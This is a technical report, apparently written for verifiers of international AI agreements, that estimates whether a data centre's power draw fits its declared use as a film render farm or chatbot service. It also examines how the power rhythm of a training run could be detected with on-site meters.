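The calculation needs a figure for energy per frame, and estimates for two films are similar. AIwire reports that *Coco* had a budget of 50 rendering hours per frame. If that means 50 hours on a whole server drawing 500 W, each frame took 25 kWh. For *The Way of Water*, Data Center Dynamics gives 8,000 thread-hours per frame, which comes to 24 kWh at 3 W per thread. The close match is partly luck, because the Data Center Dynamics article also equates 8,000 thread-hours with 3,000 virtual CPUs running for an hour, which is less than half as much. But 25 kWh per frame is probably the right order of magnitude for an expensive film.

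For a 100-minute film, with an allowance of five full-quality versions of every frame:

- 100 minutes × 60 seconds × 24 frames = 144,000 frames
- 144,000 frames × 25 kWh = 3.6 GWh for one version of the film
- 3.6 GWh × 5 versions = 18 GWh per film
- 100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876 GWh per year
- 876 GWh ÷ 18 GWh ≈ 49 films per year

The number of versions is the least certain input. Data Center Dynamics reports an average of around 500 iterations per shot on *The Way of Water*, far more than the five assumed here, but most of those must have been previews that needed little computing or changes to part of an image. TVBEurope puts the film's total use of Amazon's cloud at 3.3 billion thread-hours. At 8,000 thread-hours per frame, that is enough for only about 410,000 frames, while a three-hour film at 48 frames per second has about 520,000. Wētā's own data centre also did some of the work, but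 it was too small to have rendered hundreds of full-quality versions.

The rendering time of one Pixar film also supports a total of about 18 GWh. No Film School reports that *Monsters University* took two years to render, and a 1 MW farm running at full power for two years uses 17.5 GWh.

The next table extends the result to all four reference sizes. Some of *Coco*'s frames took 150 hours instead of 50, so the last column triples the energy, as if every frame had taken that long.

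| Site | Films per year at 18 GWh each | Films per year at 54 GWh each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | one every two years | one every six years |
| 10 MW | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| 100 MW | 49 | 16 |
| 1 GW | 490 | 160 |

Individual frames can take even longer to render. Foundry describes *Coco* scenes that first took 1,000 hours per frame, which the team cut to 450 by fixing a few bugs. Studios have strong reasons to reduce render times like these, so extreme frames are a poor guide to the average.

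AWS says that Wētā completes 10 to 15 projects per year. A 100 MW farm would therefore need three to five times as many projects as one of the industry's largest studios, each as demanding as a full-length Pixar film. For many of its projects, Wētā makes only some of the film's shots. Higher frame rates and 3D would not make up the difference. A 100-minute film shown entirely at 48 frames per second, with a separate image for each eye, has 576,000 images and would need 72 GWh, so a 100 MW site would have to finish 12 such films every year.

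Rendering on GPUs would widen the gap. A 100 MW site could power about 111,000 RTX 4090 cards, which could render the whole 100-minute film in about a minute if every frame were as simple as iRender's test interior.

Verifiers should check the units when an operator quotes rendering hours. befores & afters reports that Wētā used 1,248,087,308 hours to render the final shots of *Fire and Ash*. If those were hours on whole servers drawing 1 kW each, rendering would have drawn 142 MW for a year, and an operator's claim to be using 100 MW for rendering would look reasonable. If they were thread-hours, rendering used about 3.7 GWh, which a 100 MW site would use in 37 hours.

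Thread-hours are a much better reading, because Wētā's supervisor told The Art of VFX that *Fire and Ash* took fewer compute hours than *The Way of Water*, whose published totals are in thread-hours. Wētā FX says the longest shot in *The Way of Water* took 13.6 million thread-hours, which would use about as much electricity as a 100 MW site does in 25 minutes.

### Which chips have ray-tracing hardware?

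Nvidia's graphics cards contain RT Cores, circuits that speed up finding which object a ray hits. The accelerators that dominate AI training do not have them. According to NVIDIA (2022), neither the H100 nor its predecessor, the A100, has RT Cores, a display connector or an NVENC video encoder. Only 2 of the 66 processor groups in the larger version of the H100 can run ordinary graphics programs. NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Requirements*, the documentation for a robot simulator, lists both chips as unsupported because they lack RT Cores.

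The newer Blackwell generation has the same division. NVIDIA's *Feature Support per GPU Architecture* lists the B200 and B300 separately from the Blackwell graphics chips, and shows that these two lack three ray-tracing features the graphics chips have.

Some server cards do have RT Cores. NVIDIA's datasheet *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* lists them and names rendering and AI inference among the card's target workloads. The card draws 400–600 W, according to NVIDIA's product page. Gupte's *Where AI and Graphics Converge* presents it as a successor to the L40S, an older server card that also has ray-tracing hardware.

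| Chip | RT Cores | What it suggests in a declared render farm |
|---|---|---|
| CPU servers only | none | fits the largest studios, and unsuited to large training runs |
| A100, H100, B200, B300 | none | contradicts the declaration if there are many |
| RTX 4090, L40S, RTX PRO 6000 | yes | fits rendering, but also AI work |

An H100 can render even though it has no RT Cores, NVIDIA's dedicated ray-tracing circuits. NVIDIA lists its data-centre GPUs among the products that can run OptiX, its ray-tracing software, and a chip without RT Cores can do the same calculation on its general-purpose circuits. But a studio that bought H100s for rendering would pay far more for chips that lack the dedicated hardware. A studio might want a handful to train a neural network like the one Wētā used to work out how characters' skin moves in *Fire and Ash*, but it would be hard to explain why it had thousands.

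Suppose that 90 in 100 training sites are full of such chips, but only 2 in 100 genuine GPU render farms are. These invented figures give a likelihood ratio of 45, which would raise a 20% suspicion of training to about 92% if training and rendering were the only possibilities. But the same chips would also be normal at a neocloud or a chatbot service, so finding them mainly shows that the operator's declaration is wrong or incomplete. The verifier would still need to find out which kind of AI work the site does.

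### Cards that can render also do AI work

Finding cards with RT Cores is much weaker evidence for rendering, because companies also buy them for AI. Chinese technology companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards for AI in 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*. Most were RTX Pro 6000D, RTX Pro 5000 and RTX 5090 cards, which US export controls still allowed them to buy. These cards are useful for simpler AI tasks such as prefill, in which a model processes the user's prompt before it starts to answer.

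The Financial Times relied on unnamed industry insiders, so the total is uncertain, but companies' later orders are consistent with its report. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, mainly for inference, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Orders are a poor measure of how many cards are in use, however, because Chinese buyers expected to receive in the following months only about 1% of the cards they had ordered, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*.

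The roughly one million cards that Chinese companies reportedly bought in one year would draw about 1 GW if each needed about 1 kW, including its share of the server and cooling. That is about a thousand times the estimate for Pixar's *Elemental* farm. It would fill ten 100 MW sites, and no known studio could fill one. If an inspector found 100,000 gaming cards at a site declared as a render farm, AI inference would be a far more likely explanation than film work.

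Large-scale training on these cards is harder. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* notes that the RTX Pro 5500 lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, and that the B300 has about 3.4 times as much memory and 5.7 times the memory bandwidth. A good network between servers can make up for some of these serious handicaps. NVIDIA sells a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards for both rendering and AI, and its datasheet advertises fast network adapters. An inspector who finds such cards would therefore learn more from the interconnect than from the card model.

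### What a real rendering business looks like

A rendering business can name the released films and series it has worked on, though studios keep unreleased work secret, often because their contracts require it. A verifier can look for the company in the credits and ask how many shots it delivered. Wētā, for example, delivered 3,132 for *Fire and Ash*. Multiplying the number of frames in the shots by a reasonable estimate of the energy used per frame gives a rough figure to compare with the electricity bill. A commercial farm with hundreds of small customers will have less famous work to show, but it should still have the scene files its customers uploaded and the images it sent back.

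Films also have deadlines, so the load should rise and fall with the production schedule. Artists need quick previews during the day, and Wētā ran its high-resolution fire simulations overnight. When *The Way of Water* outgrew the studio's data centre, Wētā rented cloud capacity, which TVBEurope reports saved it from building another. Renting suits a peak that will end when the film is finished. A permanent 100 MW site would need a steady supply of films, and its operator should be able to say where they come from.

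Rendering also needs a great deal of storage, because the machines read detailed scenes and write many versions of each image. *Elemental* used 7.3 petabytes (PB) of shared storage, according to Blocks & Files. Wētā stored 18.5 PB for *The Way of Water*, and befores & afters reports 140 PB for *Fire and Ash*, with 200 to 250 terabytes of new data every day. Scaled up in proportion from *Elemental*, a 100 MW farm would need about 800 PB. The true figure could be several times lower, but a few petabytes could hardly keep 100 MW of rendering machines supplied with scenes. The text for training a large language model takes up far less space, although companies that train video models may store as much as a film studio.

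Most of the traffic in a render farm runs between storage and individual machines. *VAST Data Teams Up with Pixar to Tackle Unprecedented Data Demands*, a press release on Datanami from the company that supplied *Elemental*'s storage, describes hundreds of thousands of processors reading data at the same time. That requires a good network, but the machines send each other little data. A small group of closely linked servers would be normal for large simulations, but an interconnect joining thousands of GPUs would be expensive and rendering would hardly use it.

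Ten simultaneous productions, each using a render farm the size of *Elemental*'s, would explain only about 10 MW of a 100 MW site's load.

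## How many users would a chatbot service need to justify its power?

Chatbot serving can account for far more electricity than film rendering, but the amount depends mostly on what users ask for. Short text answers need so little energy that serving all of ChatGPT's would probably take less than 100 MW. Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own, such as writing and testing a program, need much more. A famous service that does a lot of this work can justify a site of 100 MW or more, while a little-known service is unlikely to justify even 10 MW.

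Counting users does not settle whether a site helps to develop models, however, because developers also run finished models to make training data for new ones. An operator of such a site can truthfully declare that it does inference.

### How serving a request uses electricity

The accelerators first process the whole prompt (prefill) and then write the answer one token at a time (decode). *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports that GPUs run at 80–90% of their rated power during prefill but only 40–60% during decode, because they spend much of decode waiting for data from memory. Each server works on many requests at once, and its power rises with the number in progress until the chips are saturated.

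A busy chatbot service uses less energy per request than a quiet one running a similar model, because its chips handle many requests at once. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that the energy efficiency of the whole system improved 3.2 times in tests as the load rose from 1 to 16 requests per second. A verifier should therefore accept perhaps three times the usual energy per request from a service with few users.

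### From megawatts to prompts

The basic relationship is:

average power = requests per day × energy per request ÷ 24 hours

Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of the energy that AI tasks use, including two figures that companies gave in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh, and Google measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini app. For a site that draws 300 MW all day:

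- 300 MW × 24 hours = 7,200 MWh per day
- 7,200 MWh ÷ 0.34 Wh ≈ 21 billion prompts per day
- 7,200 MWh ÷ 0.24 Wh = 30 billion prompts per day

Altman did not publish a method, but his figure is probably about right for its time. Bahi found five estimates for the default models of large chat services, made by different groups using different methods, and all are between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh.

Both company figures are now dated. Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. If short answers use less energy now than they did then, a 300 MW site would need to serve even more than 21 billion of them.

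The energy figure also has to cover the same equipment as the power figure. Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt includes the processors around the accelerators, idle machines and cooling, so it can be compared with a site's total power. Google also published 0.10 Wh for the active accelerators alone, which would make the required number of prompts 2.4 times too high. An energy figure that is too high would make the required number too low, which could help an operator with few users justify its power. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an Epoch AI guide, gives about 0.6 Wh for a message to a free chatbot, but that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. At 0.6 Wh, a 100 MW site would need only 4 billion prompts per day instead of 7 billion, partly because development energy would be counted as service.

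### Reasoning and agents need far more energy

Bahi's central estimate for a reasoning answer is 4.7 Wh, about 14 times the 0.34 Wh for a short answer, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh. It is less certain than the short-answer estimate because nine of the ten estimates behind it came from one modelling study. Direct measurements suggest that the low end of the range is realistic for some services. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), switching on a model's reasoning mode multiplied its GPU energy by about 3.7 on average, which would raise a short answer from 0.34 Wh to 1.3 Wh. Difficult questions can use much more energy. Among models that scored above 80% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, each correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 Wh.

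Agents use even more energy because one instruction can set off dozens of model calls. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 model calls. These calls processed 3.2 billion tokens and used an estimated 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh.

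Only 0.4% of those tokens were text the model wrote. About 96% came from the agent re-reading earlier material at every step. The server keeps its work on that material in memory, so re-reading it takes much less energy than processing it afresh. Hausfather assumed 10% as much and tried values from 1% to 25%. The AI companies have not published the true figure, which accounts for most of the uncertainty in his estimate.

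Other estimates are lower. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated that his median session with the same tool used 41 Wh, compared with about 600 Wh for Hausfather's. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, calculated that an agent request uses 13 times the GPU energy of an ordinary one, or 4.8 times if the server reuses earlier work. If each request in that paper is one model call, a prompt that sets off 12 calls would, with that reuse, use 58 times as much energy as a short answer, or about 20 Wh.

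The paper puts a typical agent prompt at 68,000 tokens, while Hausfather's calls averaged about 230,000, which probably explains much of the gap. He describes himself as a heavy user, so 150 Wh is reasonable for demanding professional work but likely too high for the average customer.

The next table gives the number of requests that would use all of a site's power at each reference size. The brackets give the results across the range of energy estimates.

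| Site | Short answers per day (0.34 Wh) | Reasoning answers per day (4.7 Wh) | Agent tasks per day (150 Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 71 million (24–150 million) | 5.1 million (0.7–22 million) | 160,000 (83,000–400,000) |
| 10 MW | 710 million (240 million–1.5 billion) | 51 million (7–220 million) | 1.6 million (0.8–4 million) |
| 100 MW | 7.1 billion (2.4–15 billion) | 510 million (71 million–2.2 billion) | 16 million (8–40 million) |
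| 1 GW | 71 billion (24–150 billion) | 5.1 billion (0.7–22 billion) | 160 million (83–400 million) |

To justify 100 MW, a chatbot service would need to handle anywhere from 8 million agent tasks to 15 billion short answers per day, a factor of about 1,800. If an operator declares only "inference", the verifier therefore learns very little about how many users to expect. The verifier has to ask what mixture of work the service does, which an operator with real customers should know.

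The energy needed to generate video is even more uncertain. Bahi's central figure for a short clip is 124 Wh, but the estimates range from 4.3 to 944 Wh. At 124 Wh per clip, a 100 MW site could generate 19 million clips per day.

### How much power the largest services can explain

ChatGPT is the best comparison because OpenAI has published figures for both users and messages. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, reports about 2.5 billion messages per day from more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. That is about 3.6 messages per day for each weekly user. At 0.34 Wh per message, the service would have used 1.2 Wh per user per day and drawn about 35 MW in total.

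The service has grown since. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. At the mid-2025 rate they would send about 4.3 billion messages per day. If every message led to a short answer, the load would be 61 MW. Each user may also send more messages now, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50% more messages per day six months after signing up. Even if everyone sent 50% more than in 2025, the load would be about 91 MW.

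Fry also said that users make 1.5 billion images per week. At Bahi's central figure of 1.2 Wh per image, the images add about 11 MW.

The most popular chatbot in the world could therefore deliver short answers and images from a single site of about 100 MW. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was renting 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, about 20 times as much. Spare capacity for busy hours explains some of the difference, but most of it must come from reasoning, agents, business customers and the development of new models.

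Reasoning answers could account for hundreds of megawatts. If one in four of the 4.3 billion messages led to a reasoning answer that used 4.7 Wh, ChatGPT would draw about 255 MW. Using the lowest and highest estimates of the energy per reasoning answer, the total would range from 95 MW to 1.6 GW.

Agents could account for as much power with far fewer users. OpenAI told reporters in December that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying customers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). If one in ten of them gave an agent one 150 Wh task per day, the load would be 63 MW, slightly more than if all 4.3 billion messages received short answers.

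Few other services come close to ChatGPT's scale. *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, from the Polish news channel TVN24, gives about 1 billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app, more than 1 billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025 and more than 100 million for the search service Perplexity. It warns that these monthly counts are not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly one. Someone who opens an app once a month counts in the monthly total but usually not in the weekly one. Even if every monthly Perplexity user were as active as a weekly ChatGPT user, short answers for all of them would need only about 5 MW.

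Token counts can capture business use that counts of app users miss. Google's service for software developers processed nearly 32 billion tokens per minute in October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That is about 46 trillion per day, but the power required depends on the kind of token. Couch's estimates, as Bahi reports them, are 39 Wh per million tokens re-read from memory, 390 Wh per million new input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. At those rates, Google's total could require anywhere from 75 MW to 3.7 GW. With the mixture in Hausfather's records it would be about 100 MW, though Google runs its own chips and models, which may need more or less energy. An operator who quotes a token count should therefore break it down into these three kinds.

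A verifier should also count each user only once. ChatGPT's short answers might justify one 100 MW site, but not ten whose operators all say they serve ChatGPT. The verifier has to compare the declared traffic with the total power of all the sites that share it.

### Famous, unknown and internal services at each size

The table applies these figures to three kinds of declaration. For the unknown service, it uses an assumed rate of 3.6 requests per weekly user per day, which was ChatGPT's rate in 2025. For internal use, it uses Bahi's estimate of 2,150 Wh for a software developer's day of using coding agents, which is based on the records of two people.

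| Site | Famous service | Unknown service | Company's internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | Easily justified | Plausible: 1.4 million weekly users of reasoning, or 20 million of short answers | Plausible for a large company: 11,000 developers |
| 10 MW | Easily justified | Doubtful: 14 million weekly users of reasoning, or 200 million of short answers | Only for the largest employers: 110,000 developers |
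| 100 MW | Plausible with reasoning, agents or video | Very hard to believe: 140 million weekly users of reasoning | Not credible for ordinary office work: 1.1 million developers |
| 1 GW | Only for the few largest, and only with heavy use of agents | Not credible | Not credible: 11 million developers |

The judgement on famous services assumes that the site handles a fair share of the service's traffic. To justify 1 GW, a service needs the equivalent of 160 million agent tasks or 5 billion reasoning answers per day. ChatGPT might reach that level if its users moved heavily towards agents. If only its paying customers used agents, each would need to delegate more than one task per day, with each task using as much energy as a heavy professional user's.

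A service can have many customers without being known to the public, because some companies supply models that other businesses build into their own products. Agents make this more plausible at 10 MW, where 1.6 million tasks per day would be enough to justify the power. If each business customer delegated 1,000 tasks per day, the operator would need 1,600 customers. That would take a sizeable sales operation, which somebody in the industry would know about. At 100 MW, the operator would need 16,000 such customers and enough revenue to cover hundreds of millions of dollars in chip costs every year.

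Internal use is harder to check because it has no outside users and brings in no revenue, but the number of employees and the cost both set rough limits on it. If renting an H100 costs $2 per hour, the 71,000 chips at a 100 MW site would cost about $1.2 billion per year, far more than most companies could spend on helping their own staff. Hausfather's heaviest day, with several agents working in parallel on a large data analysis, used about 11 kWh. More than 200,000 employees would have to work like that every day to use 100 MW.

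Automated work, such as sorting every document a bank receives, needs no employees, but small models do it with very little energy. Bahi gives 0.0023 Wh for classifying a text, so 1 MW would be enough to classify about 10 billion texts per day.

The exception is an AI developer that uses its models for its own research. Its agents can write code, run experiments and read the results around the clock without a person prompting each task, so the number of employees does not limit the load. The developer could truthfully call this internal use, but much of it would also be model development.

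### What outsiders can see of a real service

A large chatbot service is difficult to run without leaving public traces, because it needs a website or an app that people can find. App stores rank the most popular apps, and analytics companies estimate visits to websites. These estimates can be wrong by a large factor, but the number of users needed to justify a large site's power is so high that the error hardly matters. For example, a 100 MW site giving short answers to the public would need about 2 billion weekly users, more than ChatGPT has.

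Companies also have reasons to publicise business customers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit* reports, citing OpenAI's chief financial officer, that more than 2 million businesses use the company's models. A smaller service would have far fewer, but it should have a price list, instructions for programmers and customers willing to confirm that they pay for it. The absence of all three would be strong evidence against a claim that a load of 10 MW or more is a business service, but much weaker evidence at 1 MW, because a few large customers could use that much capacity.

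The volume of data leaving a site is of limited use for checking whether it serves a chatbot, because text takes up so little space. A 500-token answer is about 2 kilobytes, so the 7.1 billion short answers that a 100 MW site could produce in a day would total about 14 terabytes, an average of 1.3 gigabits per second. Sending each answer in small pieces as the model writes it can multiply that many times, but the total would still be ordinary for a large data centre. A low volume of outgoing data therefore does not contradict a declaration that the site serves text. Images are about a thousand times as large as text answers, so an image or video service should send out much more.

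The pattern of connections is more informative than the volume of traffic. At 7.1 billion answers per day, the site would start an average of about 82,000 answers per second for people in many places, usually with more during their waking hours. A training run, by contrast, exchanges most of its data inside the building. But the operator may route all its traffic through other buildings closer to the users, so an observer at the site would see only a few busy private links. The operator would then need to show records from the point where users connect.

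None of these traces shows how much of a site's power the service uses, so the verifier still has to multiply the traffic by a reasonable energy figure and compare the result with the load.

### When inference is part of developing a model

An operator with no users can still be doing only inference, because developers run their own models for at least three purposes while they build new ones.

In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error. It generates several attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job. A program or another model scores the attempts, and a training step adjusts the parameters to make successful ones more likely. The developer then copies the updated model back to the machines that generate attempts and repeats the cycle. Generating attempts involves the same calculations as answering customers, and it can take more chip time than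 the training step because decode uses the chips' arithmetic circuits inefficiently.

If a developer had a model make 100 attempts at each of a million programming tasks, and each attempt used 150 Wh, the total would be 15 GWh, or about six days of electricity for a 100 MW site. The task count, attempt count and energy per attempt are invented for illustration.

Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. A developer might ask a strong model for worked solutions to millions of exercises, check them and train a new model on the good ones. At Couch's figure of 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, a 100 MW site could generate about 1.2 trillion tokens per day. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which the site could generate in about two weeks.

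Developers also regularly test models to choose between versions and to look for dangerous abilities. Testing uses much less power than generating attempts or synthetic data, which could easily fill a 100 MW site. A test of 10,000 agent tasks at 150 Wh each would use 1.5 MWh, which such a site draws in about a minute. Running it 100 times per day would average only 6 MW. An operator who explains 100 MW of inference as testing would need to describe an extraordinary amount of it.

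The boundary between service and development is also unclear in principle. Some developers train on conversations with their users, so an answer can serve a customer today and become training data later. No measurement of the computation could show how the company will use the text.

### How limits on training treat this work

Proposals for international limits have mostly focused on large pre-training runs, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how inspectors could confirm that a run stays below an agreed number of operations. They acknowledge that future agreements may also have to cover inference and the later stages of training (post-training), which include reinforcement learning.

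Their scheme relies partly on compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors check some of the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. If the rules classed generating attempts for reinforcement learning as inference, it would pass this test, because the entries would be accurate. It would probably also be possible under limits on the links between groups of chips, which aim to block large training runs while allowing models to answer requests.

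Suppose a treaty allows up to 10²⁶ operations of pre-training. A developer that uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ for pre-training and another 0.8 × 10²⁶ to generate synthetic data and attempts complies with the treaty as written, but its model has benefited from 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. In practice, the uncounted share may be larger. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest included experiments and abandoned models. Much of that was probably training too, so the figure does not show how much was inference. But a rule that counted only the final run would miss most of the computing behind these companies' models.

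Existing laws differ on this point. The introductory text of the European Union's AI Act includes synthetic data generation, along with pre-training and fine-tuning, in a model's cumulative training computation. California's 2025 law on frontier models counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but does not specify whether that includes generating the attempts. Both laws impose duties on developers above a threshold but do not forbid larger runs. A treaty that copied either definition would treat some of a site's inference as training, so inspectors would need to know where the model's outputs went.

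Baker and colleagues avoid much of the problem by covering both development and deployment wherever an operator uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Under their framework, the operator declares the models, data and code involved, and the verifier checks that the declared models and outputs were produced as claimed. The operator would have to declare a large batch of synthetic data as both the output of one model and the training data of another. This is much more demanding than checking whether a site does training or inference, and they say that several of the technical methods still need substantial research.

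Without such access, a verifier can still ask who receives the answers. A public service sends them to many unrelated customers and may keep the same model in use for weeks or months. A site that generates attempts for reinforcement learning sends nearly everything to one developer, which might supply an updated model every few minutes or hours. If an operator declares that its site serves a chatbot, any load it cannot tie to outside customers remains unexplained, even if every chip is running inference.

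## Can the shape of the load tell training from the declared use?

The way a site's power varies over time can help separate uses that need the same total power. Large training runs tend to make the load rise and fall about once a second, though a long run can hold the average load steady for weeks. The load from services with live users varies with the time of day. A verifier with a fast enough meter could probably detect the once-a-second rhythm if the operator doesn't try to hide it. But some harmless computing has a similar rhythm, and equipment that protects the grid can remove it from the readings.

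### Why training power rises and falls

The iteration cadence arises because accelerators draw the most power while they calculate and less while they exchange results. In synchronized training, they all switch between these two phases together, so the power draw of the whole group rises and falls. Engineers measure the cadence in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

Ko and Zhu built a mathematical model of this load to study how AI sites might disturb the grid (*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, 2025). Kimpson, Baker and Graham adopted the model for detection and listed its parameters (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

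| Feature | Large training run | Fine-tuning job |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.5–1.5 Hz | 0.3–0.7 Hz |
| Share of each cycle spent at high power | 55–80% | 70–90% |
| Average drop while the chips synchronize | about 30% | about 80% |

Kimpson and colleagues say the figures come from published measurements of GPUs and data centres. Ko and Zhu could only loosely compare the resulting patterns with real sites, because operators keep their facility measurements secret.

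Cooling and other equipment draws fairly steady power, so the whole site's load swings by a slightly smaller percentage than the chips' load does. A training run that filled a 100 MW site would make its load swing by roughly 20–30 MW about once a second. The swing would be roughly 0.2–0.3 MW at a 1 MW site and 200–300 MW at a 1 GW site.

However, the size of the swing is a poor guide to the size of the run. Based on the figures in the table, a fine-tuning job on 10 MW of accelerators could swing by 8 MW, as much as a full training run on 27 MW. The frequency of the swings does not always distinguish the two either, since their ranges overlap between 0.5 and 0.7 Hz.

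Real loads are also less regular than the model. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), which uses traces recorded during training, describes a second ripple of 5–30 Hz that can appear during the high-power part of each cycle. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) attributes further oscillations to slow machines and to gaps in the flow of work between groups of chips. These faster variations matter less to a verifier, because a simple meter cannot record them and the site's power supplies absorb many of them.

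The largest swings happen when a whole job pauses, for example to save a copy of the model to storage. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* that such pauses can cut a facility's power from nearly full to an idle level of 20–25% within seconds. Meta's 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models reports that when tens of thousands of GPUs paused, started or stopped together, the data centre's power changed almost instantly by tens of megawatts.

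A rough calculation suggests that Meta's figure describes pauses in training more than its normal rhythm. Mughees and colleagues report that the largest Llama 3 model was trained on 16,000 H100s, which would draw about 22 MW at 1.4 kW each. A 30% drop would be at most 7 MW, while a fall to the idle level would be about 17 MW. A similar pause in a 100 MW run would cut the load by 75–80 MW.

### Why serving and rendering lack this rhythm

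Inference servers answer different requests at different times, so when one is busy, another is usually less busy. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a site of 240 servers and found that the standard deviation of power was 58% of the average for a single server but 13% for the whole site. Rendering should behave similarly because the machines work independently.

Training power does not average out like this. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured the power of H100 servers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado ten times a second. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-2 70B on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers with four GPUs each. The standard deviation of the power rose in proportion to the number of servers, so it was about eight times as large with 16 servers as with 2. If the servers had varied independently,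 it would have been less than three times as large.

The measurement covered only 64 GPUs, a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster, but it directly captured the load swings that make training visible from outside. These swings add up as the job grows, while the noise from unrelated work mostly cancels out.

### Can a meter at the site's power input detect the rhythm?

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that it would probably be difficult to classify what chips are doing from their power use if a well-resourced state were trying to cheat. Kimpson and colleagues have since tested this kind of classification on simulated power readings, with both honest and deceptive operators.

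In the simulated facility, one dominant training run accounts for 90% of the AI load. Four small training runs share another 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the remaining 5%. In the honest version, the operator has declared inference, and an inference load replaces the dominant run. The small jobs stay in both versions, so the detector has to find one large run and ignore the minor training that an inference site might reasonably do.

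The inference load combines steady power at half of peak, random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz, and short bursts when prompts arrive. Kimpson and colleagues deliberately made it noisy. It varies more than the training load in the frequency range where they look for a cadence, but the variation is spread over many frequencies.

The detector works on five minutes of readings at a time. It cuts them into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. Within each piece, every frequency receives a score:

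score = ln(strength of variation at that frequency ÷ median strength across the range)

A steady rhythm makes one frequency stand far above the others. But real runs speed up and slow down as chips overheat or network links become congested, so the rhythm moves. The detector therefore finds the best path through the 36 pieces, with a penalty of one point for each step to a neighbouring frequency:

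path score = (sum of the scores along the path − number of steps) ÷ 36

A training run gets a high path score because the path can follow its drifting cadence. Noise from inference does not stay near one frequency long enough to get a high score. One inference record that Kimpson and colleagues show scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91, which they set so that only 1% of honest records would exceed it.

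The detector caught every training run when the cadence was steady or wandered moderately, and 96% when it wandered most. A simpler test for a peak at one fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady cadence, but only 59% once the cadence wandered by about 0.1 Hz. The researchers also calculated a near-ideal test that was given the statistical properties of both kinds of load in advance. It caught every run, so the detector was never more than four percentage points behind.

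The meter can be simple. The 96% result is based on 20 readings per second, but in a separate test detection stayed close to 100% with only two. At one reading per second it fell to 33%, because the readings were too far apart to capture the cycle. Each reading also has to average over no more than half a second. Averaging over one second cut detection to 32%, because it combines the high and low parts of a typical cycle. A meter that filters out fast variation before taking its readings would need about 3.4 readings per second.

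Ordinary utility data would therefore be useless for this test, because readings taken every 15 minutes cannot show a one-second rhythm. The verifier would have to install a faster meter and protect it from tampering. Probes attached to the chips can also separate training from inference, but they require access to the hardware.

### How far to trust a simulated result

Kimpson and colleagues had no external meter readings from a large training site, so they tested the detector only on readings generated by a mathematical model. The results show that the detector would work if real sites behave like the model, but they do not establish a detection rate for real buildings.

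The training half of the model is more reliable because its parameters come from published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half from descriptions of how serving software works and have not compared it with recorded traces. This matters most for the 1% false-alarm rate, which is how often their modelled inference sets off the alarm.

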